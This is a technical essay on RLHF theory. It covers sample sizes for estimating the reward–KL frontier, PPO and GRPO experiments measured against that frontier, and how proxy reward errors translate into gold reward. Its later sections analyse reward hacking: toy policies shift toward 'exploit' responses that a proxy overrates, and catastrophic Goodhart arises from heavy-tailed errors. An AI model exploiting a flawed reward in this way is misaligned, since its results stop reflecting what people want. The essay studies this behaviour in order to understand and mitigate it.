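*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate when the log ratio of the two distributions stays close to its average. In alignment, the KL is KL(π_λ‖π0) and the samples are responses to one prompt, so an estimate needs about 150 responses at 5 nats, 8,100 at 9 nats and 5 × 10⁸ at 20 nats.

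The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL because the base policy π0 rarely produces the responses typical of the optimal policy π_λ. At a KL of 9 nats, a typical response from π_λ is about e⁹ ≈ 8,100 times as probable under π_λ as under π0. A sample from π0 much smaller than 8,100 will probably contain few or no such responses, and reweighting can't supply them.

The rule is accurate only on a logarithmic scale. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required number of samples lies between exp(KL − cs) and exp(KL + cs), where s is the typical spread of the log ratio under the target distribution and c is a moderate constant. One special case they treat is exponentially reweighted distributions, which include π_λ. Here s is the standard deviation of the reward under π_λ, divided by λ. If rewards are normal, s equals √(2KL), or 4.2 at 9 nats, so changing the exponent by s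 changes the required number by a factor of about 70.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the range with an exact condition. The paper studies how to estimate small probabilities, but its theorem also applies to Z if the probability is set to 1. Let w(y) be the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the probability of response y. In a series of problems that become harder as n grows, Ẑ/Z converges to 1 if and only if w(y)/n converges to 0 for responses drawn from π_λ, which means that nearly all of the optimal policy's responses must have a factor much smaller than n.

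If rewards are normal, ln w(y) is also normal under π_λ, with mean KL and variance 2KL, which gives the probability that w(y) exceeds n. With 10,000 responses per prompt, w(y) exceeds n for 0.02% of the optimal policy's responses at 2 nats, 9% at 5 nats and 48% at 9 nats. Reducing the share at 9 nats to 1% would take about 160 million responses, far more than exp(9) ≈ 8,100. Beh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the fluctuations of the log ratio have no upper limit, exp(KL) responses are too few, and so is any number whose logarithm exceeds KL by a fixed multiple of the log ratio's spread.

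Best-of-n needs about exp(KL + 1) draws per answer to reach a given KL. Developers can therefore use base-model samples to estimate the frontier only up to about the KL that best-of-n could reach with the same samples. Reinforcement learning often reaches a higher KL. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, the KL typically stayed under 100 nats, a range that includes values far too high to reach with any feasible number of base-policy samples.

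### Warning signs

The KL in the exp(KL) rule is unknown, so developers can instead check how many responses the estimate effectively depends on. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines an effective sample size as n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence of the shares from equal shares. It ranges from 1, when one response has all the weight, to n, when the weights are equal.

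That divergence is the same as the estimated KL of step 5, so the effective sample size is

n / exp(estimated KL),

and developers can read it off the frontier without further computation. For the six scores it falls from 5.0 at λ = 2 to 1.6 at λ = 0.5. At the right-hand end of the published curves it is about 1.07 for BeaverTails and 3.5 for TL;DR (geometric averages over prompts). Requiring at least 100 effective responses would end a curve drawn from 10,000 at 4.6 nats.

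The usual alternative is to estimate the estimator's variance from the same sample and stop sampling once it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is flawed. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance, although some problems need far more samples. That size can be astronomically large, but they also give a practical example in which each sample is 100 flips of a fair coin and the goal is to estimate an average for 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a distribution 8.2 nats away. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at sample sizes up to a million, which gave a false impression of the actual error.

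They expect KL estimates from the same sample to have similar problems, which makes the effective sample size suspect too. They suggest instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and comparing it with a threshold such as 0.01. In their coin example, this test correctly showed that small samples had not converged. They prove that the share must be small whenever the estimate is accurate. A small share implies an accurate estimate only under extra assumptions, and they give a counterexample in which the share is small but nearly all samples miss a point with half of the target's probability.

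The same can happen with a reward model, as in the earlier example where rewards look normal with standard deviation 1 but one response in a million scores 100. At λ = 8.6 the optimal policy gives that response about 10% of the time, but a sample of 10,000 from the base model will almost certainly miss it. The estimated gain is then 0.12 instead of about 10, even though the effective sample size is close to 10,000 and the largest share of the total weight is only about 0.02%. The exp(KL) rule also fails, because the spread of the log ratio is much larger than its average. The true KL is about 1.1 nats, so the rule gives a sample size of only three. These diagnostics can show that an estimate depends on too few of the sampled responses, but they can't rule out important responses outside the sample.

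### Estimating beyond the sample

A larger sample extends the curve slowly. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many responses, so raising the ceiling from 9.21 to 20 nats requires almost 50,000 times as many.

Tail extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the highest observed scores and uses it to predict how still higher scores are distributed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) does this to predict the average reward of best-of-N from far fewer than N responses. The method assumes that above some threshold a, the reward has the same density as a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation v, both estimated from the sample. As motivation, the paper shows histograms of 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote to a competition mathematics problem.

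The same fit could supply the missing part of Z. If the assumption holds, rewards above a contribute

exp(m/λ + v²/(2λ²)) Φ((m + v²/λ − a)/v),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The sample provides the rest of Z, and the dual formula then gives a frontier with no ceiling at ln n.

A related calculation in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) links the number of responses in best-of-n to the strength of the reweighting in π_λ. It approximates the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution, and the fit is close from n = 32 upwards. The comparison used simulated normal draws, so it confirms the approximation for the maximum but doesn't show whether a reward model's scores are normal.

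The accuracy of an extrapolation depends on its assumption about unobserved scores. Consider a reward that follows a normal distribution but is capped at 4 standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 10,000 from an uncapped normal distribution has a 73% chance of containing no score above 4, and would then look the same as a sample from the capped one. At 20 nats, however, the best gain is at most 4 with the cap and 6.3 without it.

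The alternative is to sample from distributions closer to π_λ. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* mentions tempering, which reduces the divergence between the sampling distribution and the target instead of enlarging the sample. With a series of policies at decreasing λ, each step only has to cover the divergence between one policy and the next. If rewards are normally distributed and the target is 20 nats from the base model, ten steps that raise the mean reward equally put neighbouring policies only 0.2 nats apart.

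Sampling from the intermediate policies is difficult. Resampling the original responses by weight only produces copies, so it does not raise the ceiling. Sequential methods resample unfinished responses instead. They generate the first few tokens of many responses, copy the promising ones, drop the rest, and continue each copy independently. This can produce high-scoring responses that were not in the original sample.

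When the reward is a sum of token scores, best-of-n on whole responses needs exponentially more draws as responses get longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that choosing the best of a few candidates for each token avoids this growth. If token scores were independent and normal, choosing the better of two candidates for each of 500 tokens would raise the expected score by 0.56 standard deviations per token, with a total KL of 97 nats.

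Reward models, however, usually score complete responses. A sequential method has to score unfinished responses by predicting their final reward, and if the predictions are poor, it drops responses that would have scored well. The estimate is still consistent if the weights are correct, but it may again need a very large number of samples.

Developers who have already trained a policy π can sample responses from it instead of from the base policy π0, and weight each one by π0(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/π(y), since they can compute both probabilities. The number of samples needed is then roughly exp(KL(π_λ‖π)), which is small if training came close to the optimum. If π has drifted in ways that don't affect the reward, sampling from it can take more samples than sampling from the base policy. This estimate comes too late to forecast the gain from training, but it can help measure how far the trained policy's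 reward falls short of the optimum.

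## Experiments that set trained models against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained two language models with reinforcement learning and compared their reward gains with the estimated frontier. The best runs of each algorithm reached 55% to 77% of the largest estimated gain, while best-of-n reached at least 98%. They attribute the shortfall to "a structural limitation of current RL methods", but weak penalties, imperfect tuning and the need for one network to serve every prompt could each explain part of it.

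### The models, the algorithms and the gains

For the safety task, BeaverTails, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat dialogues, as the base policy. They trained a reward model of the same size on pairwise safety judgements from PKU-SafeRLHF. For the summarisation task, TL;DR, they used a Pythia-1B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries as the base policy and an existing Pythia-1B reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries.

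The experiments used two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds the prediction, and clips large changes. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt instead of training a second network. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

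Both algorithms are sensitive to their settings, so the experiment included 13 runs of each on BeaverTails and 15 of each on TL;DR. The runs varied the penalty λ, the learning rate and other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt in GRPO (4 to 64). For best-of-n, n ranged from 1 to 10,000, and the KL values came from the estimator of Beirami and colleagues.

The estimated frontier extends to a KL of 9.14 nats on BeaverTails and 7.96 nats on TL;DR, and the table gives the largest gain within that range.

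| | BeaverTails | Share of limit | TL;DR | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

These figures are maxima over the whole KL range, not gains at equal KL. The limit is highest at the largest KL, but a trained policy may reach its own maximum much earlier, and in some runs KL stopped growing before reaching the end of the range. If the BeaverTails rewards for each prompt were normal, with the standard deviation of about 0.72 that the limit implies, a policy that gained 2.117 at 4.3 nats would lie on the frontier, even though its gain is only 77% of the limit's maximum. The paper's main figure does compare gains at equal KL, and both algorithms stay well below the frontier throughout.

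That figure excludes the two highest PPO runs on TL;DR, which gained 0.214 and 0.212, because their curves were too noisy. The best remaining run gained 0.187, or 48% of the limit. The maxima in the table also tend to overstate the true gains, since each is the highest of many noisy measurements.

At high KL, best-of-n matches the estimated limit partly by construction, because the estimate approaches the highest score in the sample. But the comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning doesn't depend on that estimate. With n up to 10,000, best-of-n has a KL of at most 8.21 nats from the base model. It gained 2.722 on BeaverTails, while no PPO or GRPO checkpoint gained more than 2.117 at any KL up to 9.14 nats. So a much better policy exists within the same KL budget, judged only by the reward model's score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*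 (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that recent theory has called best-of-n statistically suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward is learned.

### Weak penalties and uneven tuning

The penalties in these runs were too weak to keep the optimal policy within the plotted range. With normal rewards and a standard deviation of 0.72, the optimal policy is 9.14 nats from the base when the penalty coefficient λ is about 0.17. The PPO runs on BeaverTails used λ from 0.001 to 0.05, and even at 0.05 the optimal policy would be about 100 nats away. GRPO applies λ after rescaling rewards to a standard deviation of about 1, so its optimal policy is 9.14 nats away when λ is about 0.23. The GRPO runs used at most 0.02 on BeaverTails and 0.1 on TL;DR.

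The policies in the figure were therefore still moving much further from the base when the checkpoints were taken. This alone would not put them below the frontier, but it means the penalty did little to suppress changes that increased KL without raising the reward.

The GRPO sweeps suggest that a stronger penalty helps. Six runs on TL;DR had the same listed settings except for λ:

| λ | Largest gain on TL;DR |
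|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.225 |
| 0.001 | 0.220 |
| 0.01 | 0.243 |
| 0.03 | 0.257 |
| 0.05 | 0.276 |
| 0.07 | 0.282 |

The strongest penalty in this series produced the highest gain in the whole TL;DR sweep. On BeaverTails, four comparable runs gained 2.051, 2.034, 2.066 and 2.101 as λ rose from 0.003 to 0.02, the highest λ in that sweep. Neither sweep went above 0.1, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap further.

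These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Two GRPO runs on BeaverTails with identical listed settings gained 2.104 and 1.909. The difference of 0.033 between the best GRPO run and the best PPO run on that task is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

PPO's results varied more, with its largest gains ranging from 0.918 to 2.084 on BeaverTails and from 0.011 to 0.214 on TL;DR. Making two passes over each batch instead of one, with the other listed settings unchanged, cut the best BeaverTails gain from 2.084 to 1.698. Because PPO is so sensitive to its settings, it could well do better with more tuning. Insufficient tuning is a less convincing explanation for GRPO's results on BeaverTails, where all 13 runs gained between 1.886 and 2.117, although none of them used a strong penalty.

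### Reward variance and the speed of training

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, learn from differences in reward between the responses that the current policy writes. If all the probable responses score about the same, they have little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. Let V be the variance of the reward under the base policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

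V^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 8 thus doubles this minimum time, other things being equal. The proof uses the softmax function, which turns a language model's raw outputs into probabilities and makes the gradient of the expected reward small whenever the variance is small. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts. The theorem covers any network that generates one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

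To test the theorem, they trained Pythia-2.8B with seven reward functions on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for human preferences and as one of the seven reward functions. Five others were reward models trained on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different share of prompts for which the compared responses came from the base policy. The last was a version of ArmoRM with its scores compressed but kept in the same order, which gave it perfect accuracy but little variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, needs no second network.

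| Reward function | Variance under the base policy | Accuracy on the base policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with base-policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

After one epoch, the rise in the training reward had a correlation of 0.98 with the variance and −0.76 with accuracy on the base policy's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the compressed ArmoRM was included. The rise in ArmoRM's own score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance.

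Training speed may not account for all of the 0.98. Close to the base policy, the largest possible gain at a given KL is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, so the reward functions with more variance also allowed larger gains. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of faster training from that of a higher limit.

The variance depends on both the base policy and the reward model. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, which measures ranking accuracy, had the highest variance for every base policy, and its own reward rose the most.

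Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, which compression doesn't change. Low variance could therefore explain why best-of-n outperforms reinforcement learning after a fixed amount of training. It explains the Apple result less well, because that figure plots reward against KL, not training time. With slow training, a policy takes longer to reach a given KL, but this doesn't by itself lower the reward at that KL. A policy falls below the frontier only if it changes in ways that increase KL without increasing reward as much as that KL allows.

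### Drift that earns no reward

Perfect training steps would keep a policy on the frontier the whole way. Suppose each step finds the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_old)/η,

where π_old is the policy before the step and η sets the step size. Jin and colleagues use this update as a local model of training. It has the same form as the RLHF objective, so each step multiplies the probability of a response by exp(ηr) and normalises. After k steps, the factor is exp(kηr), which gives the optimal policy for λ = 1/(kη). The policy moves outward along the frontier even if training includes no penalty for drifting from the base.

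Real training only approximates these steps. Natural policy gradient comes closer, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every model weight, which Razin and colleagues describe as impractical for language models. Practical methods also estimate each update from a small sample. When reward differences are small, sampling noise may dominate the updates and push the policy in directions unrelated to the reward.

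GRPO also tends to waste KL by changing the relative probabilities of equally good responses, which the optimal policy preserves. It gives equally good responses the same credit, so a type of response that appears five times in a group receives five times as much total credit as an equally good type that appears once. In a simplified model, Jin and colleagues show that the log odds between two equally good types shift in proportion to the difference in their counts, so common types crowd out rare ones.

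Losing variety can increase KL a lot without increasing reward. Suppose the good responses in the running example consist of many equally likely wordings, and training raises their total share from 10% to 45.1% but keeps only one wording in a hundred. The KL is then 2.485 nats, compared with 0.408 if training kept all of them equally likely. The gain is 0.351 either way, although a policy with a KL of 2.485 nats could give a good response every time and gain 0.9. Jin and colleagues studied correctness checks, not learned rewards, so their results don't show how much of the KL in the Apple runs came from lost variety.

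The standard GRPO objective also differs from the RLHF objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the policies at which GRPO stops changing, ignoring clipping. They find that its penalty acts like KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. The result is a policy that multiplies the base probability of each response by

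1/(1 − A/λ)

instead of a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). Here A is the response's average reward after GRPO has subtracted the group mean and divided by the group standard deviation.

The loss from the different factor is easy to calculate when the reward takes two values that are equally likely under the base policy. With large groups, GRPO's final policy achieves 89% of the best possible gain at 0.77 nats and 84% at 2.4 nats. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate loss when there are many prompts. The best allocation of KL uses the same λ for all prompts, but the division effectively gives each prompt its own λ, with the weakest penalty where the reward varies least. Vojnovic and Yun show that changing both features makes GRPO recover the RLHF solution.

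Neither feature is likely to be the main cause of the Apple result. The penalties there were so weak that their exact form probably mattered little. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also don't specify which variant of GRPO they ran. PPO has neither feature, yet its best runs gained less than GRPO's on both tasks.

A different training loss doesn't necessarily help either. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) replaced PPO's objective with a squared-error loss. Their method, KLQ, predicts the penalised reward that will follow each token and defines the policy directly from those predictions. They compared it with PPO on a dialogue dataset and on TL;DR, where the policy and reward model were both Pythia-1B, as in the Apple experiment. KLQ optimised the RLHF objective about as well as PPO, although a language model judge preferred KLQ's responses.

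This result is consistent with a bottleneck outside the loss function, such as the network or the training data. The evidence is limited because Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO, so the two methods are less different than they look. Brown and colleagues did not estimate the limit, so both methods could be close to it or far below.

### One network for every prompt

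The frontier allows a separately optimised policy for each prompt, but a trained model uses one set of weights for all prompts. It has to infer from a prompt's text which responses will score well. If it can't, it will fall short of the frontier even with a perfect training algorithm.

Suppose the base policy writes style A 10% of the time and style B 10% of the time. The reward model gives A a reward of 1 on half of the prompts and B a reward of 1 on the other half, and everything else scores 0. With a KL divergence of 0.408 nats per prompt, the optimal policy raises the rewarded style to 45.1%, for a gain of 0.351. A network that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt has to raise both styles equally. With the same KL, it can write each style at most 30.7% of the time, for a gain of 0.207, or 59% of the limit. Best-of-n avoids this problem because the reward model scores actual responses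 to each prompt, so the network doesn't have to predict which ones will score well.

The shortfall in the Apple experiment may therefore have a structural cause in the network, rather than in the algorithm as Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest. One way to test this would be to train the same network to imitate best-of-n responses by supervised learning. If the network then reached the frontier, the cause would be the algorithms, PPO and GRPO. If it still fell short, a better reinforcement learning algorithm might not help much.

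Best-of-n also takes much more compute per answer, because it draws n samples where a trained model draws one. If rewards are roughly normal, the best GRPO run on BeaverTails gained about as much as best-of-400 would, and the best GRPO run on TL;DR about as much as best-of-250. The best PPO run on TL;DR matched best-of-n with fewer than 40 draws.

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. GRPO reached 77% of the limit with the 7-billion-parameter model and 73% with the 1-billion-parameter one, but the two runs also differed in task, reward model and settings. Bai and colleagues published training curves in 2022 for models with up to 52 billion parameters, but there is no estimate of the limit to compare them with.

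## Theory of the gain when the reward is only a proxy

The limits on reward gain apply to whatever score training optimises, which in RLHF is a learned proxy. By themselves they reveal little about gold reward, the score that stands for what people want. Let r be the proxy, g the gold reward and e = r − g the error. For every policy,

gold gain = proxy gain − rise in the average error,

where the rise is the average error under the trained policy minus the average error under the base policy π0. Any theory of gold reward therefore needs an assumption about how the error changes as the policy moves away from the base.

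### A proxy that is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose that for some prompt the base policy gives a bad response 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The proxy correctly scores bad responses 0 and good ones 1, but scores exploits 2 although their gold reward is 0. The proxy and the gold reward have a correlation of 0.98 over the base policy's responses. The table shows how the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for this proxy changes as the penalty λ weakens.

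| λ | KL from the base, nats | Exploits | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 3.2% | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| 0.294 | 1.839 | 18.9% | 0.899 | 0.524 |
| 0.25 | 2.668 | 32.1% | 1.123 | 0.483 |
| 0.1 | 6.858 | 99.6% | 1.895 | −0.095 |

The proxy gain keeps rising towards its limit of 1.899, but the gold gain peaks at 0.524 and then falls until the policy is worse than the base model.

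As 1/λ increases, the optimal policy's average gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r and g under that policy. Gold reward therefore peaks, and then starts to fall, when the proxy and the gold reward become negatively correlated among the responses the current policy writes. In general, the correlation under the base policy determines the gold gain only at small KL, where the gain is about that correlation times the best possible gold gain at the same KL. If the two rewards are jointly normal under the base policy, this holds at every KL and gold reward never falls, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.7 delivers 70% of the possible gold gain however far training goes.

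A policy that falls short of the highest proxy reward possible at its KL can have a higher gold reward than the policy that reaches it. In the exploit example, best-of-100 has a KL of 2.44 nats and a proxy gain of 0.99, while the optimal policy at that KL has a proxy gain of 1.06. But best-of-100 has a gold gain of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for the optimal policy, because it produces fewer exploits. It makes them 95 times as probable as the base policy does, while the optimal policy makes them about 280 times as probable. The advantage disappears with more draws, since 63% of best-of-1,000's answers are exploits. PPO and GRPO fell short of the limit on proxy reward in the Apple experiment, but this doesn't show that gold reward suffered.

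### Carrying the square-root ceiling over to gold reward

The square-root ceiling also limits the gold gain of every policy, provided σ describes the tails of the gold reward. But Mroueh points out that developers can't measure those tails, though they can measure the proxy's. Mroueh instead starts from the proxy gain and subtracts a term for overestimation.

Let π_r and π_g be the policies that maximise the RLHF objective for the proxy and for the gold reward, with the same λ. Because π_r can't beat π_g on the gold version of the objective,

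gold gain of π_r ≤ proxy gain of π_r − λ ln E_πg[exp((e − ē)/λ)],

where ē is the average error under the base policy. The last term lies between the average and the maximum of e − ē over the gold-optimal policy's responses. It is close to the average when λ is large and to the maximum when λ is small. Mroueh then assumes that this term is at least δ KL(π_g‖π0) for some positive δ, meaning that the proxy's overestimation grows as the gold-optimal policy moves away from the base. If the proxy reward is also sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² under the base policy,

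gold gain ≤ √(2σ² KL(π_r‖π0)) − δ KL(π_g‖π0).

Mroueh presents this bound as an explanation of why gold reward falls when training goes too far. The bound also rises and then falls if the two divergences grow together. If both equal K, it peaks at K = σ²/(2δ²) and returns to zero at K = 2σ²/δ².

However, the two divergences belong to different policies and need not grow together. In the exploit example, KL(π_g‖π0) can't exceed ln(1/0.099) = 2.31 nats, while KL(π_r‖π0) rises to 6.9. With a fixed δ, the bound keeps rising while gold reward collapses. The first inequality doesn't involve δ, but it is also loose. At λ = 0.1 it gives a ceiling of 1.36, while the gold gain is −0.095. The difference between the two sides is exactly λ KL(π_r‖π_g), so the bound is loosest when the proxy favours very different responses from the gold reward.

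For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes instead that the error is at most ε in absolute value for every response. The gold gain is then at most the proxy's square-root ceiling plus 2ε times the total variation distance between best-of-n and the base policy. Because the error term is added, this ceiling lies above the proxy's and can't predict a decline. The proof also contains a more useful bound in the other direction:

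gold gain ≥ proxy gain − 2ε × total variation distance.

For best-of-n, the distance is at most n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), or 0.70 for n = 10. The same argument works for any policy, and the distance never exceeds 1, so an error of at most ε can reduce the gain by at most 2ε. But ε must be at least as large as the worst error on any response, however rare. In the exploit example, ε is 1 even after shifting the proxy by the best constant, so the bound on the loss is 2, which is more than the entire proxy gain.

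### The gap between proxy alignment and gold alignment

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the inequality with an exact formula for the gold reward lost by aligning with the proxy. They call the error e the preference residual. Applying the covariance form of the gain to π_g and to π_r, with gold reward as the measure both times, and subtracting the results gives

E_πg[g] − E_πr[g] = Cov_π0( g, (exp(g/λ)/Z_g) × (1 − exp(e/λ)/E_πg[exp(e/λ)]) ).

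Here Z_g is the partition function for the gold reward. The factor exp(g/λ)/Z_g is the ratio π_g/π0, and the final bracket equals 1 − π_r/π_g. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with the residual and grows exponentially as λ decreases, which would explain why aggressive optimisation leads to reward hacking. The exploit example fits this description, with the gap rising from 0.014 at λ = 0.5 to 0.995 at λ = 0.1.

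A proxy that doubles every gold reward does not fit. In the running example with 10% good responses, the residual is then 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. At λ = 0.5, gold reward rises by 0.351 under the gold-aligned policy and by 0.758 under the proxy-aligned policy. The gap, which is the first gain minus the second, is negative and shrinks to zero as λ approaches zero.

The gap can be negative because the formula compares the policies at equal λ rather than equal KL. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ, so the proxy-aligned policy has drifted 1.584 nats and the gold-aligned one only 0.408. At equal KL they would be the same policy. A comparison at equal KL could never produce a negative gap, because π_g has the highest gold reward for its KL. The residual therefore mixes errors in scale, which change how far the policy moves and which developers can correct by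 adjusting λ, with errors in ranking, which change the direction in which it moves.

### How little an average error guarantees

The next result bounds the gap by the size of the residual on the base policy's responses. If both rewards lie between −B and B,

|E_πg[g] − E_πr[g]| ≤ (exp(2B/λ)/λ) × sd(g) × √(E_π0[e²]),

where sd(g) is the standard deviation of the gold reward under the base policy. The proof moves gradually from one reward to the other and bounds how fast the optimal policy can change along the way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that if the proxy is close to the gold reward on average, the gains from alignment carry over.

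The constant makes this guarantee very weak. For B = 1 and λ = 0.1, it is about 5 × 10⁹. Two averages of a reward between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so with sd(g) = 0.3 the bound is informative only if the root-mean-square error is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. At λ = 0.05, the strongest penalty in the PPO runs on BeaverTails, the constant is about 5 × 10¹⁸. For unbounded rewards, the proof replaces exp(2B/λ) with 1 divided by the base probability of a response. To cover every response, it has to use the probability of the least likely one, which gives a factor above 10¹¹² even for the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues.

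Some exponential growth in the constant is unavoidable as λ falls. Suppose exploits are so rare that at λ = 0.1 the proxy-aligned policy writes them exactly as often as good responses. Their base probability is then about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the root-mean-square error is only 0.004, but the gap is 0.5. Any valid constant must therefore be at least 390 at this λ, and the same construction at λ = 0.05 requires at least 58,000. So even with a better proof, a small average error on the base policy's responses would be weak evidence about gold reward after strong optimisation.

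Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers train reward models. Suppose labellers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 5 to the score of every refusal leaves the training loss unchanged, because the 5 cancels in every comparison. But at λ = 0.5, the optimal policy would multiply the relative probability of refusals by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A similar offset can arise between step-by-step and direct answers if labellers never compare the two.

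They argue that reward training must therefore record how strongly people prefer one response to another, but the example doesn't require that much. Reward differences are log odds of preference, so repeated comparisons do reveal their size. The example lacks comparisons between the two groups, and developers could determine the offset by collecting some.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced reward hacking, and they prove a result to explain why. Let r_1, …, r_n be independent draws from a distribution of reward models, for example from separate training runs. Assume that all rewards are bounded and that for every response the average score over this distribution equals the gold reward. The errors then partly cancel, and the mean squared error of the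 averaged score is 1/n times that of a single model. The previous bound then implies that the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

The constant carries over too. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for both the gold reward and the error, guaranteeing an expected gap below 0.1 would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ reward models. In practice, averaging can need far fewer models. Suppose each reward model in the exploit example independently scores exploits +2 or −2 with equal probability. At λ = 0.1, alignment with a single model produces exploits about half the time on average. Alignment with the mean of ten models produces them 1.2% of the time, because exploits outweigh good responses only when at least nine of the ten models overrate exploits.

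The assumption that errors average out to zero matters more than the rate. If every reward model gives exploits a score of 2, their average is also 2, however large the ensemble. With n models, the ensemble's mean squared error is the mean square of the shared error plus 1/n times the mean square of the independent error, so only the independent part vanishes as n grows. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will share the labellers' biases and the gaps in the data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

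### Heavy-tailed error

If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the policy and the gold reward barely change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The square-root ceiling explains why gold reward barely changes. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the proxy rose by about 10 at a KL of 0.01 nats. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, no policy at that KL can gain more than about 0.14 in gold reward. A KL penalty can't prevent this gap between proxy and gold reward, because the penalty is tiny at such a small KL.

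Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error has light tails and is independent of the gold reward under the base policy, weakening the penalty raises gold reward as far as the gold reward itself allows. This is because the reweighting factor exp(r/λ) is the product of exp(g/λ) and exp(e/λ), and when g and e are independent, the second factor cancels from the average of g. The average gold reward is then the same as under π_g, so the gap in the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues is zero at every λ, however large the residual.

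The proxy's error still reduces the gain in gold reward, because optimizing for the error uses up KL. When rewards are normally distributed and the error has the same variance as the gold reward, the proxy-aligned policy achieves 71% of the gold gain possible at the same KL.

Light tails don't help much unless the error is also independent of quality, which is a strong assumption. In the exploit example, the error is bounded, so its tails are as light as possible, yet gold reward collapses because the error occurs only on worthless responses. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal scores for Llama's texts, but this doesn't establish whether the error in those scores is independent of quality.

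### Learning from a finite number of comparisons

The results so far take the error as given. Statistical theory instead asks how large it will be after training on n comparisons. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study this for a gold reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. They assume that labellers choose according to the model behind the usual reward loss and that optimisation is exact. Their measure of failure is the gold reward of the best possible policy, π_opt, minus that of the trained policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small regularisation term, their bound for RLHF has the form

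shortfall ≤ λ KL(π_opt‖π0) + constant × (Λ/S) × √(d/n).

The first term reflects the penalty, which keeps even an RLHF policy trained on the gold reward away from π_opt. In the running example KL(π_opt‖π0) is 2.303 nats, so at λ = 0.5 this term is 1.15, more than the 0.9 by which the base policy falls short. Nobody can calculate the term for a real model, because π_opt depends on the gold reward.

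The second term is estimation error, which depends on the coverage number Λ, a measure of how well the comparisons cover the features. Λ is 1 divided by the root-mean-square difference in features between the two responses of each comparison, taken in the direction where these differences vary least. In the exploit example, if both responses in every pair come from the base policy, about one pair in 500 contains an exploit and Λ is about 22. If exploits were a million times rarer, Λ would be about 22,000. If no comparison contained an exploit, the bound would not go to zero no matter how many comparisons developers collected.

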